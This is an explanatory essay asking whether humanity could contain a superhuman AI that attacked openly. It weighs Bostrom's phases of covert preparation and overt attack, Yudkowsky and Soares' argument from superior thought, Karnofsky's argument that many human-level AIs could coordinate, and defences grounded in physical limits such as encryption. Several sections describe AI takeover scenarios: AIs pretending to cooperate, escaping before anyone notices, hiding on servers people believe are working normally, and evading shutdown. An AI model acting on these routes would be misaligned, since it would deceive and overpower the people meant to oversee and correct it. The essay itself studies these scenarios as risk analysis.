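# Whether humanity could contain a superhuman AI that attacked openly

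## The scenario and what it assumes

Most research on AI risk, meaning the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could harm people on a very large scale, concerns how developers can avoid building a dangerous AI. A narrower question is whether humanity could still contain such an AI if prevention failed. The scenario assumes that the AI is far more capable than people, that it is hostile, and that it decides destroying those who could stop it matters more than staying hidden.

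The question here is only who would win if a superhuman AI attacked openly, which depends on the balance of power between the AI and everyone who resists it. Discussions of this question easily drift into whether anyone will build such an AI, which is a forecast about technology, and whether it would be hostile, which depends on how its developers train it and what goals come out of the training. Someone who thinks such an AI is centuries away can still have a view about who would win, and so can someone who expects a friendly one next year.

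Even careful writers combine the question of whether an AI could overpower humanity with the question of whether it would be misaligned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes takeover risk as the chance that AI "might be misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". Much of the vocabulary used to discuss this risk comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's map of the book's central argument, treats the two questions separately. One thesis is that an early superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system's intelligence reveals little about its final goals.

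People who disagree about whether a superintelligence could be controlled may still agree about how powerful it would be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to be able to disable all its rivals easily and keep the AI under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect the AI to be just as powerful but don't think it would stay under control. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one side prevail over all others. So a strategist racing to build superintelligence first may well agree with a campaigner trying to ban it, and with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that humanity would lose a fight against it.

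### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do about as wide a range of mental work as a person. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, including science, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it similarly, as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Amadori and colleagues also record a stronger usage, in which a superintelligence surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters a good deal in a fight, because an AI could outthink every individual scientist and general and still face billions of people with armies, institutions and computers of their own.

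An AI is misaligned when it has goals that conflict with what its makers or humanity want. An open attack is action that people can recognise as hostile while it is happening. Covert preparation means gathering resources and advantages while appearing harmless. Takeover means the lasting loss of human control to AI, whether or not anyone dies.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes Bostrom's wording, an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination", and treats gaining it as a separate step that comes after the AI's rapid rise in intelligence but does not follow automatically. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines it more strictly, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. An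 attacker could fall well short of that standard and still win because the defenders were slow or made mistakes, so showing that an AI lacked a decisive strategic advantage in the strict sense would not show that people were safe from it.

Containing an AI can mean keeping it confined to the computers and channels its developer has allowed it (containment at the source) or, if it is already loose, stopping it from damaging people or the systems they depend on (containment at the point of harm). Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats both under the heading of "correction", and its examples show how much they can differ in difficulty. A laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world might be very hard to eradicate. Carlsmith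 thinks humanity's corrective efforts might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but sees no guarantee. An open attack will often mean that containment at the source has already failed. However, an AI could also attack while its only copy still runs in its developer's data centre, and defenders would then be in a far better position than if they had to hunt for copies.

An AI could have reasons to attack people without hating them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, set out in 2012, is that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. An AI with almost any long-term aim will achieve less of it if someone switches the AI off or rewrites the aim, so it has a reason to resist both. It also has a reason to gather money, computers, energy and materials, including from people who are already using them, because these help with nearly everything. These intermediate goals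 follow from ordinary planning and do not require a built-in drive for power. The thesis does assume an AI that plans over a long period and cares how the world turns out. A system that merely answered questions one at a time would have much less reason to resist anything. The scenario takes hostility as given, but the thesis suggests that the AI's opponents would be whoever can switch it off and whoever competes with it for resources.

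### Hiding and striking

The distinction between hiding and striking comes from a takeover scenario in the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, summarises its four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself, and at first do most of the improving for it.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities climb steeply.
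3. **Covert preparation.** It works out a robust long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, and escapes human control if it has to.
4. **Overt implementation.** It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

In Bostrom's scenario, the overt phase begins when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. The AI might first attack people and any automated systems capable of intelligent opposition. Bostrom adds that an AI sure it was invincible might not target people at all, but its construction projects would still kill them by destroying their habitat.

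In that story the AI comes into the open only once nobody can stop it, so there is little point in asking whether humanity could contain it then. The question is worth asking only if the AI might attack earlier, while the result is still in doubt. Whether it would have reason to depends on its incentives. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), makes the case for patience on the grounds that a digital system that does not age can plan over spans that people hardly consider. The timing matters enormously for the defenders, because an AI that attacks after thirty years of quiet preparation would be more dangerous than an equally intelligent one that attacks a week after escaping.

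### Five assumptions

The expectation that an open attack would succeed rests on five assumptions, which its proponents do not always state:

1. The gap in ability between the AI and its opponents is very large.
2. The AI gains more by attacking openly than by hiding or making a deal.
3. It has the means to act in the physical world.
4. The defenders cannot cut it off in time.
5. No AI of comparable strength is on the human side.

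The gap in ability is the hardest of these to define. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, lists among his core propositions that a system with enough intelligence relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage. It objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. Bostrom does set a demanding standard for the abilities he calls superpowers, which include strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research. The guide *Superintelligence 8* explains that an ability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. It also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to the modest increase in brain size that gave humans their dominance, but Davis replies that the much larger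 increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Davis suggests that a superintelligence might be to people as elephants are to mice, which elephants do not rule despite having far bigger brains.

The size of the gap also affects whether the AI would attack. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, a weak AI might obey, an AI roughly as powerful as humanity might make deals or trades, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. If that is right, the AIs with the most reason to attack are also the most likely to win, so it would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities of the five assumptions as if they were independent. A weaker AI might still attack if it misjudged its own strength or had run out of better options.

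An AI can also be highly intelligent and still be in no position to act. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) treats a fast catastrophe as requiring six conditions, and sets separate thresholds for intelligence, knowledge, control and competence, with world-shaping impact at the end of the chain. "Fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years. A new superintelligence may lack knowledge that its plan depends on, and if it can get that knowledge only slowly, the catastrophe is no longer fast. If the AI is attacking openly, people know they are under attack and can respond during every month it spends learning or building what it lacks. An AI that is still hidden can delay without giving people this chance to respond.

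Whether the AI would face rivals depends partly on how quickly it became superintelligent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports Bostrom's three speeds for the passage from human level to superintelligence: decades to centuries (slow), months to years (moderate) and minutes to days (fast). An AI that made the passage in days might have no peers, while over several years other developers would have time to catch up. But *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that even a fast transition could leave no group far ahead of another. A world of many strong AIs might also not last. In the "multipolar" scenario of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, treaties or other outside pressures hold every AI short of a decisive strategic advantage, yet one could still pull ahead later. If abilities grew quickly inside laboratories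 while little reached the wider economy, outsiders would have a poor view of what existed until developers chose to deploy it. Governments could then be late in recognising both the threat and the AIs that might help them against it.

### How often people argue the point

Much depends on the gap in ability, and *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives a rough count of how many people argue from it. The study took interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form show whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives, and used language models to break each guest's reasoning into chains, each made up of a conclusion and the premises leading to it. Two models worked separately from a summary of the guest's views, and a third compared their results and produced the final version. Each premise is a claim about present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about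 cause and effect, a value judgement or a definition. The models also added premises that the guest had left unspoken but that the argument needed.

One of the chains is from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe. LeCun says that AGI will arrive gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that designers can control how AI behaves. The models added the unstated premise that gradual arrival leaves time to develop safety measures. LeCun concludes that sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence leading to extinction is implausible. These steps all concern whether a hostile superintelligence would appear, so someone could accept every one and still think that people would lose if it did.

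The study came out in December 2025, and a revision in September 2026 expanded it to 2,597 chains. Two doctoral students checked 200 of them and accepted 196 without reservation. The researchers label one argument about existential risk "Intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable". In this argument, AI quickly passes human level, and people cannot control, negotiate with or contest it because a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. Four speakers made this argument, in six of the 115 pessimistic chains on existential risk. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, and ten that a self-improving AI would escape human control.

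More than four speakers probably depend on the idea. Twelve made an argument that ends with a sufficiently capable AI overriding or displacing humanity, which assumes that the AI wins. Optimists were not much more thorough. Four speakers said that people can oversee an AI, unplug it or shut it down. Two said that rival AIs would keep one another in check. Two said that the necessary computing infrastructure takes years to build and that an AI could not spread quickly. One said that an early superintelligence would still depend on human infrastructure to survive. These replies bear on the five assumptions, but the counts are small, come from one podcast's guests, and are not evidence of who is right.

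The study is more informative about what kind of disagreement this is. Truong and colleagues compared 7,477 pairs of opposed chains of reasoning on existential risk and looked for the point where each pair first diverged. Claims about cause and effect were 11.5 percentage points more common at that point than among all premises, and value judgements were 5.4 points less common. The two sides want much the same things but disagree about how the world works, and evidence can narrow that sort of dispute. The researchers thought that experiments, evaluations or simulations could directly address how manageable an AI catastrophe would be. They expected research to set bounds on whether human control and safeguards can work, but never to resolve the question fully.

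## The case that humanity would lose

Two different arguments support the view that people would lose an open fight against a misaligned AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a mind far better than any human's would find a way to win that people would not foresee. Holden Karnofsky's argument rests on the number of AIs, and would hold even if no single AI were smarter than a capable professional. An objection to one argument may therefore not apply to the other.

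### The argument from superior thought

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", on MIRI's website, gives the short version of their argument. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the long version, and its sixth chapter is titled *We'd Lose*. Much of the essay explains why developers would fail to give a powerful AI the goals they intended, but the scenario already assumes that failure. The part about a fight has five steps.

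Yudkowsky first argues that human ability is not an upper limit. His example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game in about a day. MIRI's 2025 statement *The Problem* adds that Go programs took only a year to go from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. MIRI also cites the advantages of computer hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, although computers are still far less energy-efficient than brains. Developers can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large a brain humans could evolve.

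Yudkowsky also thinks an AI could learn from much less evidence than people need. One bit of data that a reasoner could not predict can rule out at most half of the probability across its hypotheses. At that rate, twenty bits could single out one hypothesis from about a million. Scientists usually need far more data than that to settle on a theory, so an AI could in principle need much less than they do, though nobody knows how close a real machine could get to the limit.

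Go is a favourable case because AlphaZero had the exact rules, could easily play itself over and over, and learned after every game whether it had won. Nobody can practise a war against humanity that way. But this step of the argument requires only that ability can go well beyond the human level, which seems hard to deny. How long AI will stay near the human level is less certain. If AIs about as good as people at programming, security and research exist for several years before a far stronger one does, the stronger one will arrive in a world that already uses them and has had time to take the danger seriously. That would not refute Yudkowsky, but it would make the later steps harder to predict.

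Raising and training a person takes decades, but a developer can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as are available. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that once computers can do something at all, they can soon do it quickly and in bulk. Recognising speech and drawing three-dimensional graphics in real time required the best machines for only a few years. So they expect that soon after AIs become capable enough for a million copies to take over, a million copies will be running. They estimate that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, but they don't rely on the figure because they doubt that one running copy will ever be much like one person.

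The third step is that the weaker side cannot foresee how it will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a person playing Stockfish, the leading chess program. The player can be sure of losing but can't say which moves will beat them, because anyone who could predict the program's moves could play as well as it does. The book also compares humanity to a cavalry force of 1825 that meets a modern army. The cavalry is in a worse position than the chess player, who at least knows every legal move. Its officers might have prepared for faster guns, but could hardly have prepared for radar or guided missiles, since nobody had yet done the science behind them.

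Yudkowsky argues in "AGI Ruin" that a sufficiently powerful mind needs only a "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", meaning a way of affecting the world with moderate capacity, such as an internet connection. He says it would then easily acquire overwhelming capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure, and gives speculative molecular machinery as an example. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a less exotic start, with the AI using human computers, factories and laboratories for as long as it needs them.

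The last step in the argument is that people would get no second try. Yudkowsky expects that researchers would work out how to build safe superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. He thinks practically all the danger comes from having to succeed on the first attempt that matters, because he expects failure to kill everyone. Practice on weaker systems helps only partly, because some problems may not appear until an AI is strong enough to be dangerous.

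Yudkowsky's point that there is no second try is about building an AI, but it also applies to fighting one. A plan for stopping a superintelligence would get its first full test during the attack. The AI would have a similar problem, though. Yudkowsky notes that an AI attempting some huge task in the world would not get a thousand failed tries, because people would notice. A hostile AI whose first open attack failed while people could still shut it down might not get another. The lack of a second try makes defeat far worse for humanity, but it doesn't show that the AI's first attack would succeed.

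### How much rests on the gap

On the usual reasoning, an open attack succeeds only if five assumptions hold. Yudkowsky and Soares derive most of them from one, that the AI is far more capable than people. They argue that if the gap is large enough, the AI will find physical means to act, get out of reach before the defenders can cut it off, and gain by attacking because it can pick its moment. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that pulling the plug would fail because a smart AI escapes before anyone knows there is a problem. Yudkowsky expects a misaligned AI to give no sign of its aims until it is nearly certain of winning from the first open blow. However, the gap between AI and people does not settle whether another AI of similar strength would side with humans.

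The argument is hard to test because it puts so much weight on the gap. The claim about technology covers any system with "sufficiently high cognitive powers", so an AI that tried and failed would not refute it, because that AI's powers were evidently not sufficient. A defender would need to know how high is high enough, and neither the essay nor the book's online answers give a way to measure it. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, makes the related objection that this definition merges understanding with acting and so builds the conclusion into the premise.

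The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that an AI could understand the world extremely well and still be unable to change much in it. That is a factual question, and the answer might differ between a system that only answers questions and one that runs a company's computers all day. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists whether a misaligned AI's attempt to overthrow humanity would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open.

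### Whether experiments would slow it down

New technology normally takes years of trial and error, and thinking faster does not make a chemical reaction finish sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They write that a civilisation of minds that thought a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

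They illustrate this with a shopping trip that takes three hours, two of them spent riding to the store and back on a horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the riding to twelve minutes, but the hour in the store remains, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only two and a half times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast. If a share *w* of a project is waiting that thinking cannot shorten, more thinking can speed the project up by at most a factor of 1/*w*, so a project that is one-tenth waiting can go at most ten times as fast.

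They reply that a clever enough mind can also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. It may find that old data already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many rough tests at once instead of a slow, careful one, or combine several experiments and untangle the results, though that is hard. It can build equipment that runs experiments faster. Or it can skip the test by designing something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

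The examples Yudkowsky and Soares give support this only up to a point. The Human Genome Project was planned to take fifteen years and $3 billion, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Most of the mapping happened in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. So people working on a bottleneck can go enormously faster once they have the right tools. But developing those tools was part of the project, which still took thirteen years. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that faster and better thinkers would have had the tools much sooner. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the project's history how much sooner.

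Einstein is their other main case. By their count, eight years passed before astronomers tested general relativity on new data, by photographing stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919. The theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so a careful thinker could have accepted it without waiting. However, Einstein's example is chosen in hindsight, and many attractive theories have failed when tested. Recognising a true theory is also easier than making a new machine work, since machines fail for reasons that have little to do with the basic physics. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers who build space probes can tolerate few failures, so they put far more thought into getting a probe right beforehand than programmers put into software, which is easy to fix later.

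*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* replies directly to Yudkowsky's illustration. It argues that most of what an AI would need to learn is specific to the technology it wants, so the AI could not gather the data secretly through experiments on something else. An operator could therefore probably delay the technology by years, with a little cooperation from the rest of the world. This assumes that the operator still controls what the AI does. In an open attack nobody would, and the defenders would have to find and close its laboratories.

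Neither side has good estimates of how long the need for experiments would delay the AI. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls for engineers to work out how much sooner some advanced technology would arrive if a large number of AIs worked on it at human speed, or at a hundred times human speed. Epoch AI found almost no work of this kind. Without it, the length of the delay is a matter of judgement, and the delay could decide the outcome if the AI attacked before finishing its experiments.

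### How far chess is a guide

A war between an AI and humanity would be unlike chess, in which the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and they start with equal forces and take turns. The AI would have to guess at much of what its opponents had and what they were doing, and some of its plans would depend on how particular people reacted under stress. Hidden information would also work against people, who might not know where the AI was running or what it had built.

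The equal start probably matters most. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that AlphaZero was superhuman at chess only from an equal start. It puts the program's strength at about 3,500 on chess's Elo rating scale and the value of an extra pawn at about 200 points. The best grandmasters are rated around 2,800. A gap of 700 points means that the stronger side can expect about 98% of the points in a long match, but it is worth only three or four pawns. On those figures, a grandmaster who started with an extra rook, conventionally worth five pawns, should beat a program that would easily beat the same player from an equal start.

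The arithmetic is rough, because a pawn is worth more in some positions than in others. But it shows that enough extra material can make up for even a very large difference in skill. The defenders in an open attack would start with nearly all the armies, factories and power stations, but nobody can work out from chess how much superior thinking that would offset.

According to the same essay, AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. Stockfish is also far better than any human, so these losses don't suggest that a human could win, but they show that a program beyond all human players can still lose to a near equal. Experts could also follow most of AlphaZero's moves, and they understood many of the strange ones after playing out a few variations. In a war against an AI, understanding its moves afterwards would help somewhat if the war was long, but very little if it was short.

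Another critic looked for Stockfish's weaknesses and ended up closer to Yudkowsky's view. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes positions that people understand and the program misjudges. They include fortresses, which are defensive set-ups that the stronger side cannot break through, and composed puzzles a couple of hundred moves deep, in which a person can see that every move is forced but the program cannot sort through the possible lines of play. Stockfish still beats every human. By analogy, an AI might be worse than people at a fair number of things and still win a struggle for control of the future. So a list of things AI does badly is weak evidence that people would win, unless the defenders could steer the conflict towards those things and keep it there.

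The chess comparison shows only that someone can predict the winner without predicting the moves, provided the two sides start roughly level and one is far more skilled. People who demand to know exactly how an AI would win are asking for a prediction that a beaten chess player couldn't have made about their own loss. But the record of the chess engine Stockfish gives no reason to expect a win from an unequal start.

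### Cavalry against a modern army

The comparison with 1825 better reflects unequal starting positions, but it gives the AI's side equipment that a new AI would not have. A modern army depends on refineries, chip plants, machine-tool makers and millions of trained people. If a tank battalion arrived in 1825 with only what it carried, it would win its first battles easily and then run out of fuel, shells and spare parts. A newly hostile AI might be even worse off, since it could have designs for better weapons without having any of them built.

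Supply also tends to decide long wars. *Phillips O'Brien's "War and Power"* (The Weekly Sift, 2026) summarises the military historian's argument that analysts pay too much attention to the forces each side has at the start. War games built on those forces often end in a quick victory. The nations that entered the First World War all planned for one, and none of the plans worked. Real wars soon use up the original soldiers and equipment, and some kinds of equipment turn out to be obsolete. If a war between people and an AI went the same way, the side that could replace its losses would have the advantage, and at the outset that would be the human side.

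Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would not need an industrial base of its own at first. It could take control of existing machines and use existing robots to build better robot factories, until it no longer needed people. They argue that the first humans built a technological civilisation from nothing, and a superintelligence would start with that civilisation already in place.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a historical essay from January 2026, gives some support to this case with the example of the Norman conquest of England. At Hastings in 1066, a few thousand Norman and allied troops beat the army of a much larger kingdom that was poorly prepared for their way of fighting. The Normans then reorganised landholding, the law and church offices to put their own people in power. They did not need a homeland bigger than England because they took over England's land and institutions.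 The essay proposes that a superintelligence with a similar advantage in planning, coordination and tools could do the same to humanity.

However, the Normans crossed the Channel with an army, and an AI would have to acquire one. Cases like Hastings are also a biased sample, because looking for small forces that conquered large societies reveals little about how many tried and failed. And a conqueror can take over the losers' farms more easily after the battle than during it. In an open attack, people would still largely run the power stations and factories that the AI depended on. They would know it depended on them and could shut them down, though only by doing themselves serious harm.

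The cavalry comparison is still partly right. People cannot prepare for weapons based on science they don't have, and a big enough lead in technology can outweigh almost any number of soldiers. But an AI would have to turn its knowledge into equipment before it had that lead. A war that started before then would look more like a contest for control of the factories than a fight between the forces of 1825 and those of today.

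### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people would be in trouble even if the AIs had no superhuman inventions. His 2022 post on Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, briefly repeats the usual case about superintelligence, then sets it aside. He asks readers to imagine AIs with roughly human abilities, able to do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, and to suppose that they work together to overthrow humanity. He worries about how many of these AIs there would be.

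The number comes from the difference between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Training takes an enormous amount of computation, once. Running the finished system takes much less, so whoever trained it already has the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs partly by comparison with biology. Computer scientists measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. He assumes 10^30 FLOP to train the system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy:

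- 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years of running time.

The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, as he says. By his comparison, the copies would outnumber the employees of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one and the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one, and would equal between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

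The division is correct, but the result depends heavily on its inputs. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run each copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. If each copy needed ten times as much and nothing else changed, there would be about 32 million copies. He replies that using all the central estimates would make the population larger, because the computation needed for training would rise by more than the computation needed to run each copy. He chose his figures to fit an AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036. The calculation also gives total running time, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. Hardware that did the training in six months could run about 600 million copies at a time, and hardware that took two years could run about 160 million.

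*Counting AGIs*, a later attempt at the same estimate, treats the cost of running each AI as the main unknown. If that cost is high, only a few could run at first, and the world would hardly change initially. If it is low, there could be hundreds of millions or more. A hundred million AIs, each as productive as an average American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce, which was 135 million in 2024.

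Epoch AI's figures for existing hardware suggest that Karnofsky's number is no longer far off. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips could exist, based on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory between 2025 and 2027. This memory is the component that limits chip production. The paper then multiplies the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once. An agent is one continuously running session of an AI model that carries out tasks. Agents run through nights and weekends, so each one works 168 hours a week, a little over four times a standard working week. The table converts Karnofsky's copies in the same way.

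| Estimate | Running at once | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's human-level AIs, around 2036 | about 300 million | about 1.3 billion |
| Li and Bye, most capable current models, chips made through 2027 | tens to hundreds of millions | 140 million to 700 million |
| Li and Bye, a cheaper current model, same chips | about 1.9 billion | about 8 billion |

The world's capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch, November 2026), Jason Li estimated that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which run more agents per unit of raw computing power. Three years of 4.6-fold growth would multiply capacity almost a hundredfold, but one year's growth doesn't show that the rate will last.

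These estimates count hours of work without accounting for skill. Karnofsky's copies can each do more or less any intellectual job that a person can do at a computer, whereas Li and Bye's agents are sessions of existing models, which work faster than people but produce results of uneven quality. The hardware that Karnofsky's argument requires may therefore exist well before 2036, but the argument also requires AIs that can match people across that whole range of jobs, and those don't exist yet.

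Some five billion people of working age would also outnumber three hundred million copies by about sixteen to one. But Karnofsky calls three hundred million only a starting point. He thinks the AIs could reach the billions by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on the machines they had. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human ones today, and that those researchers might improve AI greatly without any new chips.

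Adding workers does not speed up research proportionally, however, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* finds that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even with millions of virtual researchers. This weakens Karnofsky's argument only somewhat. His argument requires the AIs to gather more resources than people have, and much of that work, such as running businesses or searching software for flaws, is easier to divide up than research.

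### People own the machines

The obvious objection is that these AIs would be software on servers that people own and could switch off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs. He says they could lose if everyone could see that they were trying to defeat humanity, because people could then attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are and cut the AIs' numbers drastically.

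Karnofsky answers that before fighting, the AIs would look for property and computers safe from shutdown. They would do this with help from human allies, or by hiding their activity on machines that companies believed were working normally. A fairly modest amount of safe hardware could hold a very large population of AIs, which could then earn money, do research and acquire military equipment. Until then, most of them would behave well. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids isolated, hopeless revolts until it sees a chance for everyone to act together. He expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars also have them and still break out quickly.

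He also doesn't think people would be safe if they ran only a few human-level AIs. The world would still be full of computers able to run more of them, which he describes in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that escaped could copy itself onto those computers, with little competition for them.

So the argument depends on covert preparation. Karnofsky wants readers to be as worried about these AIs as about a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison is fair only once the AIs have somewhere safe to run, because nobody on Earth could reach that planet, and until then the AIs would be running in buildings on Earth that need power and cooling. If they attacked before then, people could carry out the shutdown he describes, provided they acted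 fast enough and accepted the loss of the work the AIs were doing for them.

Karnofsky's argument also requires the AIs to be on the same side. When critics reply that many companies and governments will have AI and keep one another in check, he answers that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that conflict with people's and are willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of people. That follows from his premise, but his argument depends heavily on it. If half of the 300 million copies worked faithfully for people, the attackers would face an equal number of AIs as well as most of the world's armies and factories, and the argument from numbers would favour the defence.

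## The case that humanity could hold out

People who think humanity could withstand an open attack often say that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI that understood the world far better than anyone would still face physical limits. It could not, for example, send a signal faster than light or do unlimited computation with limited energy. If people could build defences around such limits, the defences would hold however clever the attacker was.

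Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have turned this idea into a programme for security engineers. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), they hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They think good safeguards could force an AI to spend more time, computing power and energy, and make people more likely to notice what it is doing, though they do not claim that a perfect defence is possible. In an open attack people already know they have an enemy, so delaying the AI would probably matter more than detecting it.

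The RAND researchers begin with a threat model, a precise description of what an attacker can do, and then ask whether a defence would hold against it. The answer is easier to check than a claim about any AI with "sufficiently high cognitive powers". In their example, Alice sends a message to Bob while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan's abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. In response, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment so that no radio signals leak out, and switch to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a method whose secrecy does not depend on how much the attacker can compute.

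A limit on intelligence protects people only if an attack requires the AI to do what the limit rules out. *The Power of Intelligence* uses chaos theory to argue that atomic-scale uncertainties can grow, sometimes surprisingly quickly, until large-scale motion is impossible to predict. *superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that a capable AI would choose plans that do not depend on such predictions. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the physical limits lie far above human ability and that a strong advantage in only one or two respects may be enough to win. Both replies seem right, so defenders need to find tasks that the limits rule out and arrange matters so that an attack depends on them.

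### Encryption

Breaking encryption is the clearest example of a task that can be too hard for any attacker. A computer scrambles a message using a key, which is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. An attacker who knows nothing about the key and has no better method must try values until one works, which on average means trying half of them.

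Physics sets a price on this search. *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, a personal essay on the limits of computing, mentions Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Suppose that an AI could capture the sun's entire output, about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, and that trying a key cost it no more than one erased bit:

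- 1.2 × 10^34 ÷ 3 × 10^-21 = 4 × 10^54 keys a year.
- Half of all the keys is about 6 × 10^76.
- 6 × 10^76 ÷ 4 × 10^54 = 1.5 × 10^22 years, about a trillion times the age of the universe.

Greater intelligence would not make it practical to search for the key, on either an ordinary or a quantum computer. A cleverly designed machine could avoid some of the energy use, because Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information. A quantum computer could also search in far fewer steps, roughly the square root of the number of keys, but that would still be about 2^128 steps, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion steps a second. Using a trillion quantum computers at once would make the search only a million times faster.

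But an intelligent attacker would look for a way to avoid searching. The calculation assumes that the cipher has no mathematical weakness, and nobody has proved that about any cipher in everyday use. Cryptographers trust these ciphers because many capable people have tried to break them and failed.

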